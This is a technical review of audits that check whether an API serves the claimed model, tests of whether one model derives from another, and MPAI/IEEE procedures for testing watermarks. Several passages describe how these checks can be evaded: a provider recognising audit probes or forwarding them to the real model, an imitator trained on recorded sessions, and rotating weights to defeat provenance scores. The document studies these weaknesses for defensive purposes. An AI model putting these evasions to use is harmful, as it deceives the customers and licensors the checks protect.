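The coding tasks fit the first deployment and the probes fit the second, so neither kind of evidence alone rules out every deployment on the list. But no single deployment fits both. The largest combined value is 0.002, so the auditor rejects the claim. When Lu and colleagues served the 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B in a permitted configuration, a rule requiring one deployment to fit both kinds of evidence detected it in every audit. A rule that let each kind fit a different deployment detected it in 66.7% of audits.

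### How well CertClaim works

Lu and colleagues tested eight claims in 18 combinations of claim, agent software and task set. CertClaim's average AUROC was 0.992, while none of the six existing methods exceeded 0.77. At the 5% level, CertClaim detected every substitute in 16 combinations and 80% of substitute audits in the other two, both of which involved the coding model Devstral. Nearly all the misses involved merges of Devstral with up to 25% of its predecessor.

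The measured false accusation rates were between 0 and 7.1%. Lu and colleagues call a method valid if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is at most 5%. This standard is lenient for small samples. The 7.1% rate, for example, comes from 84 honest audits and has an interval of 2.7 to 14.9%. In one configuration, the official 8-bit release of Qwen3-Coder, CertClaim rejected 25% of honest audits. Lu and colleagues suspect that the serving software changed slightly between calibration and audit, a change that the 5% guarantee doesn't cover.

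A provider that recognises the probes can defeat the most sensitive part of the test. When the claimed model answered half of the rank-based probes, detection of the 4-bit version fell from 100% to 15%. Lu and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 35 minutes on eight GPUs to imitate recorded sessions of Qwen3.5-27B. With the probes forwarded to the real model, CertClaim detected this imitation in 2.5% of one-batch audits and 35% of four-batch audits. CertClaim is therefore much better at detecting substitution by a careless reseller than by one that has studied the method.

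For a closed model, the reference is the developer's own endpoint, so the test can't detect changes that the developer makes there. Lu and colleagues reached the five closed models through a commercial gateway and had no independent record of which checkpoints it served. The results for these models therefore show that CertClaim can distinguish the gateway's model names, but they don't confirm which checkpoint was served under each name.

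### Substitution on a fraction of requests

In *partial substitution*, a provider sends some requests to a cheaper model and the rest to the claimed one. When open-model services did this in a quarter of sessions, CertClaim detected it in 71 to 100% of one-batch audits, depending on the claimed model. It detected a service that sent 30% of GPT-5.6 Sol's calls to GPT-5.4 Mini only half the time, and using four batches instead of one did not improve the rate.

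*API-TAIL* addresses partial substitution for auditors who have the claimed weights but cannot see the provider's settings. A change of settings shifts all the answers a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most unchanged and makes a few very unusual, and the method relies on this difference.

The auditor runs each answer through the claimed model and computes the surprisal of every token, which is minus the logarithm of its probability. A score for the whole answer compares the total with what the model would produce at temperature T:

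z(T) = Σ(surprisal − expected surprisal) / √(Σ variance of surprisal).

Suppose the claimed model gives one token a probability of 90% and a single alternative 10% at every position of a 30-token answer. It would choose the alternative about three times. An answer with the alternative at eight positions has a z-score of 3.04.

If the provider uses a higher temperature, all answers contain more alternatives. The auditor therefore tries 151 temperatures and picks the one that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. At a temperature of 1.25, the alternative in the example has a probability of 14.7%, and the same answer's z falls to 1.85. The auditor then counts the answers with a z above 3.

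Temperature is not the only setting that can change a model's answers, so the auditor also needs a list of permitted settings. API-TAIL ran the claimed models in 16 to 19 configurations for each test condition, took the 95th percentile of the number of unusual answers in each configuration, and used the highest as the threshold. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B the threshold was 7, so a provider failed an audit of 200 requests if at least 8 answers were unusual. If a provider substitutes another model on 10% of requests, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model, and roughly 8 of those have to look unusual for the provider to fail.

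On 26 ordinary endpoints that the team treated as honest, the false accusation rate was at most 6.9%. The table shows the power with 200 requests:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Longest answer | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 30 tokens | 9% | 33% | 73% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 400 tokens | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% | 7% |
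| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 tokens | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 tokens | 29% | 89% | 100% |

A model from another family is easy to detect even at 5%, but the previous release of the same model often passes. Doubling the number of requests to 400 raised the 33% in the first row to 62% but had no effect on the third row at 10%. The second and third rows involve the same model under the same name, so the difference between them probably comes from how the two hosts serve it.

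API-TAIL provides further evidence against a wide tolerance. When the team fixed the temperature at 1, the threshold had to cover every permitted temperature, and the power to detect 10% substitution fell to zero in three of the four test conditions. In the fourth, short answers from Gemma, the fixed temperature worked about as well, so a simple tolerance can be enough for some models and requests.

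### Who should write the list?

Researchers disagree about which changes to permit, most visibly changes in number format. *IMMACULATE* (2026) treats serving a model in 8 bits as a violation if the provider advertised 16 bits. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) defines identity by model family and size, and treats versions that differ only in number format as variants of the same identity.

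| Work | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| *IMMACULATE* | Violation if the provider advertised more bits | Violation if the provider advertised more bits |
| Lu and colleagues | Permitted | Substitute, even if official |
| *API-TAIL* | Permitted | Permitted |
| *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification* | Same identity | Same identity |

The same honest 4-bit service could therefore pass one audit and fail another without either test making a statistical error.

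A list written by the auditor alone risks leaving out settings that providers use. The developer of Qwen3.8-27B applies a presence penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, on its own endpoint. The API-TAIL team knew this only from an earlier study of the endpoint. Without penalties on the list, the test falsely flagged the developer's own service in 26.9% of audits with short answers. Another provider disclosed that it adds a system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged its service in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. The list included a default system prompt, but allowing that prompt evidently doesn't cover all others.

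A provider writing the list alone would have the opposite incentive. Every extra entry gives the service another way to pass, and some entries may resemble a cheap substitute. Lu and colleagues prove a lower limit on the number of independent answers needed to detect a substitute:

N ≥ 2(1 − α − β)² / δ,

where α is the false accusation rate, 1 − β the power, and δ the Kullback–Leibler divergence per answer (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the substitute and the closest permitted deployment. With α = 5% and a power of 90%, a δ of 0.01 requires at least 145 answers. If the provider adds a deployment that reduces δ to 0.001, the minimum becomes 1,445.

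Lu and colleagues suggest that providers and users agree on the list, for example in a service agreement. The provider could sensibly propose entries, since it knows its own settings, and the auditor could measure how much each one reduces the test's power before the buyer accepts it. The auditor can avoid some of that loss by dropping the entries without reasoning from the comparison if the bill shows that the service used reasoning tokens.

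The agreement may allow a change of model as well as changes in settings. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a relay's customers may have accepted a disclosed fallback to another model, whose answers would differ from the official model's without breaching the contract.

### When the provider changes its deployment

A provider that adopts an unlisted setting may fail an audit even if the setting is harmless. The parties can add the setting to the list for future audits, but they shouldn't let the provider add entries after seeing a failed result, because it could then excuse almost any failure. If the model is open, the auditor can produce a reference by running the weights in the new configuration, but if it is closed, someone has to collect new answers from the developer's endpoint. The parties also need to record when each list applied.

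A list of permitted ways to serve a model can cover changes to its settings, but not a switch to new weights. DeepSeek, for example, announced that requests for deepseek-v4-flash would temporarily go to V4.1-Flash. Even when a provider announces such a switch, it has to make a new claim for the new model, with its own references.

Providers may also change deployments too often for one audit to capture. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) note in *Ventor-QTest* that a service can switch between machines, number formats and routing rules over time, and they model it as a sequence of changing distributions. Such switching conflicts with CertClaim's rule that an honest provider stays in one deployment throughout an audit. A provider that answers some requests with 16-bit weights and others with the official 8-bit release could lose the protection of the 5% limit even if both deployments are permitted.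 The parties could list a particular mixture as a separate deployment, but each proportion the provider might use would need its own entry and calibration runs.

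## Tests of whether one model derives from another

A developer who suspects a rival of copying its model has to show that the rival's weights derive from the developer's, even if fine-tuning has since changed nearly all of them. The rival usually claims to have trained its own model. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Llama3-V, whose developers presented it as their own work although it reused another team's model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5.

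### What counts as derivation

Model B derives from model A if one or more operations, applied in sequence to A's trained weights, produced B. Such operations include fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning and merging. Unlike relatedness, derivation has a direction. Llama-2-chat and Vicuna are related because both descend from Llama 2, but neither derives from the other.

The network equipment company Cisco has published a definition along these lines, called the Model Provenance Constitution. It links two models if one began its training from the other's trained weights, if one is a distilled imitation of the other, if a mechanical operation such as quantisation or merging produced one from the other, if the files are identical, or if any sequence of these steps connects them. It also lists eight resemblances that don't count:

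- independent reproduction, as with OpenLLaMA, which has Llama 2's architecture and tokenizer but separately trained weights;
- membership of one family in different sizes, as with Llama 2 7B and 13B;
- a shared family name with separate training on different text, as with T5 and mT5;
- separate training runs that used the same random seed;
- architectures on which different teams converged;
- layers that happen to have the same dimensions;
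- a shared vocabulary;
- a shared training objective.

Shared training data doesn't count either. Cisco labels ambiguous pairs independent because a false accusation can lead directly to a licensing dispute, while manual review may still catch a missed derivative.

Two models that share only a random seed don't count as derived from one another, because the weights they have in common were never trained. A seed determines the random numbers that fill a network before training, so two teams that run the same code with the same seed start from identical weights. Traces of those starting weights may survive in both finished models, and a test that compares weights could then give a false positive.

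### Excess similarity in the answers

Unrelated models agree fairly often, so a black-box test of derivation needs a baseline. In one collection studied by Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, the two most similar pre-trained models chose the same next token on 64% of random prompts. The team therefore tests whether the suspect model agrees with its alleged parent more often than with any of several control models known not to be its ancestors.

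The tester sends the same T short prompts to the suspect g, the alleged parent f and the controls, and records each model's most probable next token. Prompts such as "To be or not to" are no use, since almost any model would continue them the same way. The similarity of f and g is the share of prompts on which they agree:

μ = (1/T) × (number of prompts x with f(x) = g(x)).

The tester computes the same share, μᵢ, for each control i, then uses a z-test for two proportions to test the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts the suspect agrees with the alleged parent 450 times and with the closest control 380 times. The difference of 0.07 is about 3.2 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.0007. With only 100 prompts, the same shares would give a p-value of 0.16.

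The tester concludes that one model derives from another only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control. The thresholds follow the Holm–Bonferroni method. With ten controls and a significance level of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.5%, the next at most 0.56%, and so on up to 5% for the largest. If nobody has named a suspected parent, the tester ranks all candidates and controls by their similarity to the model being tested, then uses the same procedure to check that the top-ranked one is more similar than each of the others.

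Nikolić and colleagues applied the test to two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. The first had 10 pre-trained models and 100 derivatives, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The second had 57 pre-trained models and 383 derivatives, all below 1 billion parameters, and included models specialised in fields such as medicine and coding. All the pre-trained models in a collection served as controls. With 3,000 prompts, 90 to 95% of accusations were correct, and the test identified the parent of 80 to 90% of derivatives. When the tester named a suspected parent in advance, nearly all accusations were correct.

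In the second collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised the share of derivatives found from 56% to 77% but lowered the share of positive results that were correct from 95% to 92%. The null hypothesis concerns similarity, and a model trained independently on similar text may be more similar to the alleged parent than to the controls. With enough prompts, the test will detect this difference. The 5% significance level therefore limits errors caused by the random choice of prompts, but not how often the test classifies an independently trained model as a derivative.

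The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, 45% of accusations were wrong in the first collection and over 90% in the second. A coding model naturally agrees with other coding models, so if the controls include no other coding models, the agreement looks like inheritance.

A large control set can cause the opposite error if it includes the suspect's relatives. Suppose the suspect is a fine-tune of Vicuna, the alleged parent is Llama 2, and Vicuna is one of the controls. The suspect will probably agree with Vicuna most often, so the test will wrongly indicate that it doesn't descend from Llama 2. The study doesn't cover developers who alter their model's answers to evade the test.

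### Removing what all networks share

A tester who has both sets of weights can compare the numbers directly, but reordering the neurons disrupts this comparison. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) avoid the problem by multiplying matrices together before comparing them. Language models are mostly built from residual blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, a matrix W_in carries the input to the block's neurons and a matrix W_out carries their results back. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the product M = W_out W_in.

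For example, the two-neuron network from the first section has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 4 and 5, so the product is 4 × 2 + 5 × (−1) = 3. Swapping the neurons only changes the order of the two terms, so the product is still 3. Doubling a neuron's incoming weight and halving its outgoing weight also leaves the product at 3.

However, these products look alike even in unrelated models. Training a residual network concentrates M along the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury remove this common part by subtracting the average diagonal entry from the diagonal:

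R = M − (tr(M)/d) × I,

where tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d the width of the matrix and I the identity matrix.

Suppose one model's product has the rows (−5, 1) and (1, −3), and an unrelated model's has (−3, 1) and (1, −5). Cosine similarity is 1 for lists of numbers in the same proportions and around 0 for unrelated lists. For these two products it is 32/36, or 0.89. The average diagonal entry is −4 in both. Subtracting that average from each diagonal entry leaves (−1, 1) and (1, 1) for the first model and (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the second, and their cosine similarity is 0.

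The final score, called a centered residual signature score, averages the similarity of the remainders over all blocks. The tester declares two models related if their score is higher than the reference's score with every one of a set of independently trained models.

Thakur and Khoury tested the score on two benchmarks of models they had trained. The first had 45 pairs of small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters. In 21 pairs, one model was descended from the other. The other 24 pairs were unrelated, including three with distilled students. The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, after pruning removed 70% of the weights, and the highest for an unrelated model was 0.004. The second benchmark had 52 pairs of simpler residual networks.

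The centered score had an AUROC of 1.0 on both benchmarks, but so did plain cosine similarity between the weights. When the team disguised the descendants among the simpler networks by reordering and rescaling their neurons, the AUROC of plain cosine similarity fell to 0.80, while the centered score didn't change.

The team also compared Llama 2 7B with ten public models of the same depth and width. Llama-2-chat and Vicuna scored 0.995 and 0.996, but Code Llama, which Meta trained much further on code, scored only 0.336. The seven unrelated models were two versions each of OpenLLaMA and Baichuan, plus Amber, InternLM and Yi. All seven scored below 0.00005 in absolute value according to the paper's text, but its table lists 0.0004 for the first version of OpenLLaMA, which is still far below Code Llama's score.

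A copier might still be able to defeat the score by rotating the model's internal coordinates. Models like Llama multiply each coordinate by its own learned scale, but a copier can first multiply these scales into the matrices that follow and set the stored scales to 1. Rotating the coordinates then leaves the function unchanged, apart from rounding, and destroys the similarity of the remainders. Thakur and Khoury argue that such models resist rotation because it would mix coordinates with different scales, but after the first step the scales are all equal.

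### Other signals in the weights

Singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions, don't change under rotation. GhostSpec, a method by Wang and colleagues, compares the largest singular values of products of matrices from attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another. It should therefore still work against the rotation disguise if the tester first multiplies each model's learned scales into its weights. It can also compare models of different depths, because it searches for the best match between their layers and applies a penalty for each layer it skips.

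Tests of the method covered 55 pairs of models built around Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. Sheared-Llama 1.3B, a heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2, scored 0.889 out of 1, and an 11-billion-parameter expansion of Mistral scored 0.976. Among the unrelated models, Qwen2.5 7B scored at most 0.01, but OPT 6.7B reached 0.50 against Llama 2. Qwen2.5 and OPT also differ from Llama 2 in architecture, so they are easier to tell apart from it than an independent reproduction such as OpenLLaMA would be.

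Cisco's free Model Provenance Kit combines five signals into one score:

- the geometric relations between the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual tokens;
- the lengths of the embeddings;
- the weights of the normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes;
- the way the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- the cosine similarity of a sample of weights from corresponding layers.

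The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, because models such as StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer without sharing any weights. In a test on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs, it misclassified four at a threshold of 0.70. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with 4 layers of half the width, so the kit apparently missed four related pairs and flagged no unrelated ones.

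The kit's first stage doesn't fit Cisco's definition. According to Cisco, identical architecture specifications are enough to classify two models as related before the kit loads any weights. By this rule, a model that exactly reproduces another's architecture but has new weights would count as a derivative. The kit classified OpenLLaMA and Llama 2 as unrelated, so it evidently compares the weights of some such pairs, but Cisco doesn't explain in the announcement how those pairs are selected.

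### Changes in knowledge

A test by Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, uses both weights and answers. If θ_P and θ_C are the weights of the alleged parent and the suspect, and θ₀ the weights from which the parent's own training started, the tester builds a third model with the weights

θ_Δ = θ₀ + θ_P − θ_C.

This "evolution model" is meant to contain the knowledge from the parent that fine-tuning changed or erased. The tester puts the same questions to all three models and converts their answers into vectors. A small network, trained on known parent–child pairs, then combines the suspect's vector with the evolution model's. The closer the result is to the parent's vector, the stronger the evidence that the suspect derives from the parent.

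This score, unlike the others, also estimates how many generations separate two models. In image classifiers, direct parents typically scored 0.83 to 0.88, grandparents 0.54 to 0.57 and unrelated models at most 0.20. Shang and colleagues therefore suggest thresholds of about 0.3 for any descent and 0.7 for direct parentage.

The language-model experiments used 27 descendants of Llama 3.1 8B and 51 of Qwen2.5 1.5B, all from Hugging Face. The test detected 97% of true relationships for the Llama models and 99% for the Qwen models, and wrongly flagged 2% and 1% of unrelated pairs as related. Results were similar for 20 further models from four other families. However, 20 models can produce rates of 98% or 99% only if each is counted several times, so those figures are less precise than they look.

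The theoretical argument is weaker than the experiments. Shang and colleagues offer a proof that only true descendants can satisfy the relation between the three models, but they assume that the difference between two unrelated models can't behave like the result of fine-tuning, which is the point in dispute.

The method also needs θ₀, which developers of large models rarely publish. For Llama, the team instead used the public base model as θ₀ and treated its fine-tunes as the parents. This shows that the method can link a fine-tune to its descendants, but a licensor more often wants to know whether a model descends from the base. The team also found no suitable grandparents among the language models, so it tested siblings instead.

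### Which model is the parent?

Most of the scores in these tests are symmetric, meaning they don't change when the two models are swapped. A high symmetric score is equally consistent with A being the parent of B, B being the parent of A, and both descending from a third model. To tell these cases apart, the tester needs other evidence, such as signed training records or an asymmetry in the models themselves.

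Some operations leave evidence in the weights of which model came first. After quantisation, for example, one model's weights look like rounded versions of the other's, so the rounded model must have come later. *Stemma*, a research prototype published on Hugging Face, correctly identified the original in all seven pairs in which one model was a quantised, pruned or vocabulary-extended version of the other. It abstained on the three pairs that involved ordinary fine-tuning, an adapter or continued pre-training.

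In these harder cases, the size of the weights doesn't reliably show which model is the parent. In the eight tensors that *Stemma* compared, instruction training shrank the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B but enlarged those of SmolLM2-135M. A rule that the model with smaller weights is the parent would therefore be right for SmolLM2 and wrong for Qwen2.5.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe et al., 2026) describes how to reconstruct the order of fine-tuning steps without access to the weights, using only the probabilities that each model gives to texts supplied by the tester. Fine-tuning on a task makes the answers in its training examples more probable, and a child model inherits much of this increase from its parent.

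Suppose a developer fine-tuned a base model on maths to make model A, and then fine-tuned A on summaries to make model B. The table gives invented values for the average log-probability per token, where values closer to zero mean a better fit:

| Model | Maths | Summaries | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −1.5 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| A | −1.0 | −2.0 | −1.8 |
| B | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

A direct parent and its child should differ by an increase on exactly one task. For any ordered pair of models, the method therefore computes

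s = (largest increase) − max(second-largest increase, size of the largest decrease).

From A to B, only summaries improve, so s is 0.4. From B to A, summaries get worse and nothing improves, so s is −0.4. From the base to B, maths improves by 0.5 and summaries by 0.4, so s is only 0.1, which suggests that a step is missing in between. An algorithm then picks the family tree with the highest total score, which here is base → A → B, with a total of 0.9.

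Ogawa and colleagues trained 25 such trees of seven or nine models, starting from two Llama models and one Qwen model. Given 100 training examples per task, the method found the right parent for 74% of models, compared with 62% for a tree built from the similarity of outputs and 32% for guessing that every model descends directly from the base. A variant that compares sets of tasks reached 84%, but it needs a threshold, which the team chose using other trees.

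An outside tester rarely has the original training examples. With new examples of the same tasks, the method's accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 51% for output similarity, a small difference given how much the results varied between trees. On the trees grown from Llama 3.1 8B, the method found only 23% of parents, fewer than the naive guess did.

In the experiments, the tester also had information that would be hard to get in a real dispute. The tester knew the base model and every task used in fine-tuning, and no intermediate model was missing. If B's true parent were missing, the algorithm would have to assign B a different parent.

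### Merges with several parents

A merged model has at least two parents, so it doesn't fit into a family tree, and Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges for this reason. Merges can also make the black-box test fail when nobody has named a parent. That test requires the most similar model to beat all the others, but an equal merge may agree about equally often with both of its parents, in which case the test would find no parent.

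Comparing weights works better, but it may identify only the common ancestor. Developers usually merge fine-tunes of one base model, so the merged model still resembles that base. A merged descendant of Llama 2 scored 0.976 in Wang and colleagues' test, the same as an ordinary fine-tune, but the score doesn't show which fine-tunes were merged.

*Stemma* tries to identify which models were merged and in what proportions. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of the merge and of each candidate, then looks for a few candidates whose differences, each scaled by its proportion, add up to the merge's. Suppose two weights differ from the base by (2, 0) in one candidate and by (0, 4) in another. If they differ by (1.2, 1.6) in the merge, it contains 60% of the first candidate's changes and 40% of the second's.

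On four merges, the prototype found 79% of the true parents and reported no false ones, and its estimates of each parent's share were off by 7 percentage points on average. It found only 58% of the parents in the two merges made with TIES, a method that drops small changes and resolves conflicts before combining the rest. The tester has to supply the base model and a list of candidates that includes the real parents.

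A merged model can also be closer to the base than either of its parents, contrary to the common assumption that models drift further from the base with each generation. In one of *Stemma*'s examples, the parents were at distances of 0.00082 and 0.00161 from the base, but their merge was at 0.00068 because the two sets of changes partly cancelled out. A tester who assumed that the model nearest the base was the oldest would wrongly conclude that the parents derived from the merge.

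### Distillation

A distilled student can inherit its teacher's behaviour without inheriting any of its weights. In Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 benchmark, distilled students scored an average of 0.002 with their teachers, compared with 0.003 for independently trained models. Thakur and Khoury define derivation by inherited weights, so they count the students' low scores as correct. Cisco treats distillation as indirect descent, so by its definition the test would have missed these students.

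Cisco's definition is also hard to apply because it sets no minimum amount of imitation. Many developers train on text written by other models, and a few thousand model-written answers among billions of pages would hardly make a new model a student of the models that wrote them. Cisco lists synthetic training data among the questions its definition hasn't yet settled.

A black-box test may well flag a model that closely imitates another, but it can't distinguish imitation from copied weights or similar training data. These explanations may have very different legal consequences, so a licensor who suspects copying should follow up a black-box match by comparing the weights. If the weights don't match, the suspect model may still have been distilled from the licensor's.

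Shang and colleagues tried to detect distillation by reversing it. They distilled the suspect student back into a network with the alleged parent's architecture and starting weights, then tested whether this proxy descended from the parent. On image classifiers, the test detected 76% of students that were about 65% accurate, but only 36% of those that were about 49% accurate. Even the best students were much less accurate than the original model, which had an accuracy of 90%.

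Better students were easier to detect, which is helpful because they are also the most likely to take customers from the original developer. But the team reported only the test's power for this experiment. Starting the proxy from the alleged parent's initial weights could also make unrelated models look like descendants, so the false accusation rate would need checking before anyone relied on the result.

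### Would the results hold for a public library?

The samples in these studies are tiny next to the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face.

| Test | Sample | Unrelated models | Important untested case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | 483 derivatives in two collections | 10 and 57 popular pre-trained models | Developers who try to evade the test |
| Thakur and Khoury | 97 benchmark pairs and 10 public models | Same architecture, different seeds; distilled students | Rotation after removing the learned scales |
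| Wang and colleagues | 55 pairs around two base models | Qwen2.5, OPT and Yi, among others | The same rotation |
| Cisco | 111 pairs | 56 pairs, including reproductions and shared tokenizers | Deliberate disguises |
| Shang and colleagues | 78 language models, then 20 more | Models from other lineages | Distilled language models; true grandparents |
| Ogawa and colleagues | 25 trees built for the study | None; every model belongs to the tree | Unknown tasks, missing models, merges |
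| *Stemma* | 20 models in 190 pairs | 25 pairs with the same architecture, different seeds | Direction after ordinary fine-tuning, beyond three pairs |

A test that produces no false matches in a small sample could still produce many in a large library. If it produces none in n independent trials, its false match rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). This limit is about 5% for the 56 unrelated pairs in Cisco's benchmark. For the 24 in the GPT-2 benchmark, the formula gives about 12%, but the actual limit is higher because those pairs reuse the same few models and so aren't independent. At a false match rate of 1%, comparing one model with 2 million others would produce about 20,000 false matches.

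Formal p-values don't help much when there are so few unrelated models to compare against. Thakur and Khoury's rule compares the suspect with the highest-scoring of n unrelated models, and the smallest p-value it can give is 1/(n + 1). With the seven unrelated models in the Llama 2 study, that is 1/8, so even a perfect match wouldn't be significant at the 5% level. The tester would need at least 19 independently trained models of the same shape, and few architectures have that many.

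Accidental matches should nevertheless be rare when a test compares weights. Each matrix product in Llama 2 7B has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or about 17 million. If the remainders of two unrelated models were random numbers, their cosine similarity would typically be about 1/4,096, and the average over 32 blocks would be about 0.00004. Most of the seven unrelated models have reported scores of this size or smaller. Code Llama's score of 0.336 is thousands of times larger, and a search of 2 million models wouldn't produce such a score by chance.

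Comparing weights would therefore produce false accusations mainly through systematic causes, such as two teams starting from the same random seed. *Stemma*, like Thakur and Khoury, gave its independent models different seeds, so neither shows how large this effect is. Black-box tests are more prone to false accusations, because a larger library contains more models trained on similar text.

The bigger problem with weight comparisons is probably that they miss derivatives. The centered score applies only to models with the same depth and width, so it can't link Sheared-Llama to Llama 2. A search can also find only the ancestors in its database. Cisco's database has fingerprints of about 150 base models, which may be enough to identify the base of a popular fine-tune, but it won't show which of thousands of intermediate models a developer started from.

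Finally, a larger benchmark would need reliable labels, and for most public models the only record of ancestry is what the uploader wrote. Nikolić and colleagues had to verify the larger of their two collections less thoroughly. If an uploader hid a model's origin, a correct detection would count as an error. Researchers can avoid this by training the models themselves, as Ogawa and colleagues did, but this is practical only for small families of models.

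## The MPAI and IEEE tests for watermarks and fingerprints

Each team that developed a test of ancestry chose its own models, ways of disguising them and measures of error, so the results are hard to compare. The standards organisation MPAI has written a common procedure for testing identification methods, and IEEE, an engineering association that issues standards, has adopted two versions of it. The procedure measures how well a method works, but it can't be used to certify that a particular model is what its supplier claims.

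### MPAI and its reasons

MPAI (Moving Picture, Audio and Data Coding by Artificial Intelligence) is an international non-profit founded in September 2020. Its *Neural Network Traceability* (2024) covers two ways of recognising a neural network. A watermark is a deliberate change to the network that can carry a message, called the payload. A fingerprint is information that a tester reads from the unaltered weights and compares with stored records.

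The two main reasons MPAI gives for this work are that networks are expensive to produce and that customers increasingly want someone to certify the quality of the services built on them. MPAI's *Neural Network Watermarking Technical Specification* (2023), a set of slides, puts the price of an AI solution at $6,000 to $300,000. The slides also mention applications that can use several alternative networks, where it matters which one produced an answer. In a later list of requirements, MPAI proposes giving each network an identifier like a DOI, the permanent identifier of a scholarly article. MPAI also proposes using a fragile watermark, which shows that someone has altered the network.

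There are four documents so far:

| MPAI document | Content | Issued by MPAI | IEEE version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking V1.0 | How to test watermarks | January 2023 | IEEE 3304-2023 |
| Traceability V1.0 | Adds tests for fingerprints | November 2024 | IEEE 3309-2026 |
| Traceability V1.1 | The same robustness tests, with chapters on software and workflows | 2025 | None listed |
| NNW-TEC V1.0 | Test results for three technologies | May 2026 | Submitted as P3315 |

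IEEE's board approved the first of these, IEEE 3304, in November 2023, and AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 3304* (2024) dates its publication to February 2024. IEEE (2026) approved the second, IEEE 3309, in March 2026 and published it in June, when MPAI had already moved on to V1.1. In its May newsletter, MPAI (2026) announced that it would also submit NNW-TEC (Neural Network Watermarking – Technologies) to IEEE for adoption without changes.

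MPAI calls the versions of NNW-TEC "snapshots" of its general procedure and of how well current technologies perform, and expects to update them as the technologies develop. This is sensible, since a watermark that survives every known removal method may not survive a new one.

The introduction to NNW-TEC (MPAI, 2026) names traceability V1.0 as the source of its methods, but the reference list gives V1.1, so it is unclear which test procedure the snapshot used. The robustness tests are the same in both versions, so the discrepancy probably doesn't affect the results. It still matters to anyone citing the results, because V1.1 allows people to keep using V1.0 only if they name it explicitly.

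### Testing a watermark

A watermark is robust if a detector can still find it after someone has modified the network. The procedure in MPAI's traceability standard has six steps:

1. The tester selects M unmarked networks and D payloads.
2. The tester puts each payload into a copy of each network, which gives M × D marked networks.
3. The tester applies one modification at one strength to all the networks, marked and unmarked.
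4. The detector examines each network and reports whether it contains the watermark. The tester counts false positives (marks reported in unmarked networks) and false negatives (marks missed).
5. If the method also has a decoder, it tries to read the payload, and the tester counts the wrong symbols.
6. The tester repeats the procedure with other strengths and other modifications.

The standard lists seven modifications:

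| Modification | What the tester does | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds random numbers to the weights of one or more layers | Standard deviation 0.1 to 0.3 times that of the layer's weights |
| L1 pruning | Deletes the smallest weights in each layer | 1 to 90%, or up to 99.99% in a single layer |
| Random pruning | Deletes weights at random | 1 to 10% |
| Quantisation | Stores the weights in fewer bits | 32 down to 2 bits |
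| Fine-tuning | Continues the training | Up to half the original number of epochs (passes through the training data) |
| Distillation | Trains another network on the first one's outputs | 10,000 to 1,000,000 examples, 1 to 100 epochs |
| Overwriting | Adds further watermarks of the same size | 2 to 4 |

For B-bit quantisation, the standard spaces the 2^B available values evenly over the range of the weights. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.2 at 4 bits and 0.33 at 2 bits. The spacing depends on the largest and smallest weights, so a few extreme weights can make the rounding much coarser for all the others.

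Under the standard, the tester also compares the network's performance before and after marking, which MPAI calls imperceptibility, and records the memory and time needed to insert and detect the mark. For the performance comparison, the datasets should have at least ten times as many entries as the network has trainable weights, so a model with 7 billion trainable weights would need at least 70 billion entries.

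### What the error rates mean

The robustness test divides both kinds of error by the total number of networks, M × (D + 1). With 10 original networks (M) and 9 payloads (D), the tester examines 100 networks, of which 90 are marked and 10 are not. A detector that reports a watermark in every network makes 10 false positives, so its reported false positive rate is 10%. But it is wrong about every unmarked network, so an innocent developer would face a 100% chance of a false match.

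| Detector | Reported false positives | Unmarked networks flagged | Reported false negatives | Marked networks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Flags 2 unmarked networks and misses 9 marked ones | 2% | 20% | 9% | 10% |

The tester could make the first detector look better by using more payloads. With 99 payloads instead of 9, only 10 of the 1,000 networks would be unmarked, so the reported false positive rate would fall to 1%. A reader who knows D can correct for this. Multiplying the reported false positive rate by D + 1 gives the share of unmarked networks flagged, and multiplying the reported false negative rate by (D + 1)/D gives the share of marked networks missed.

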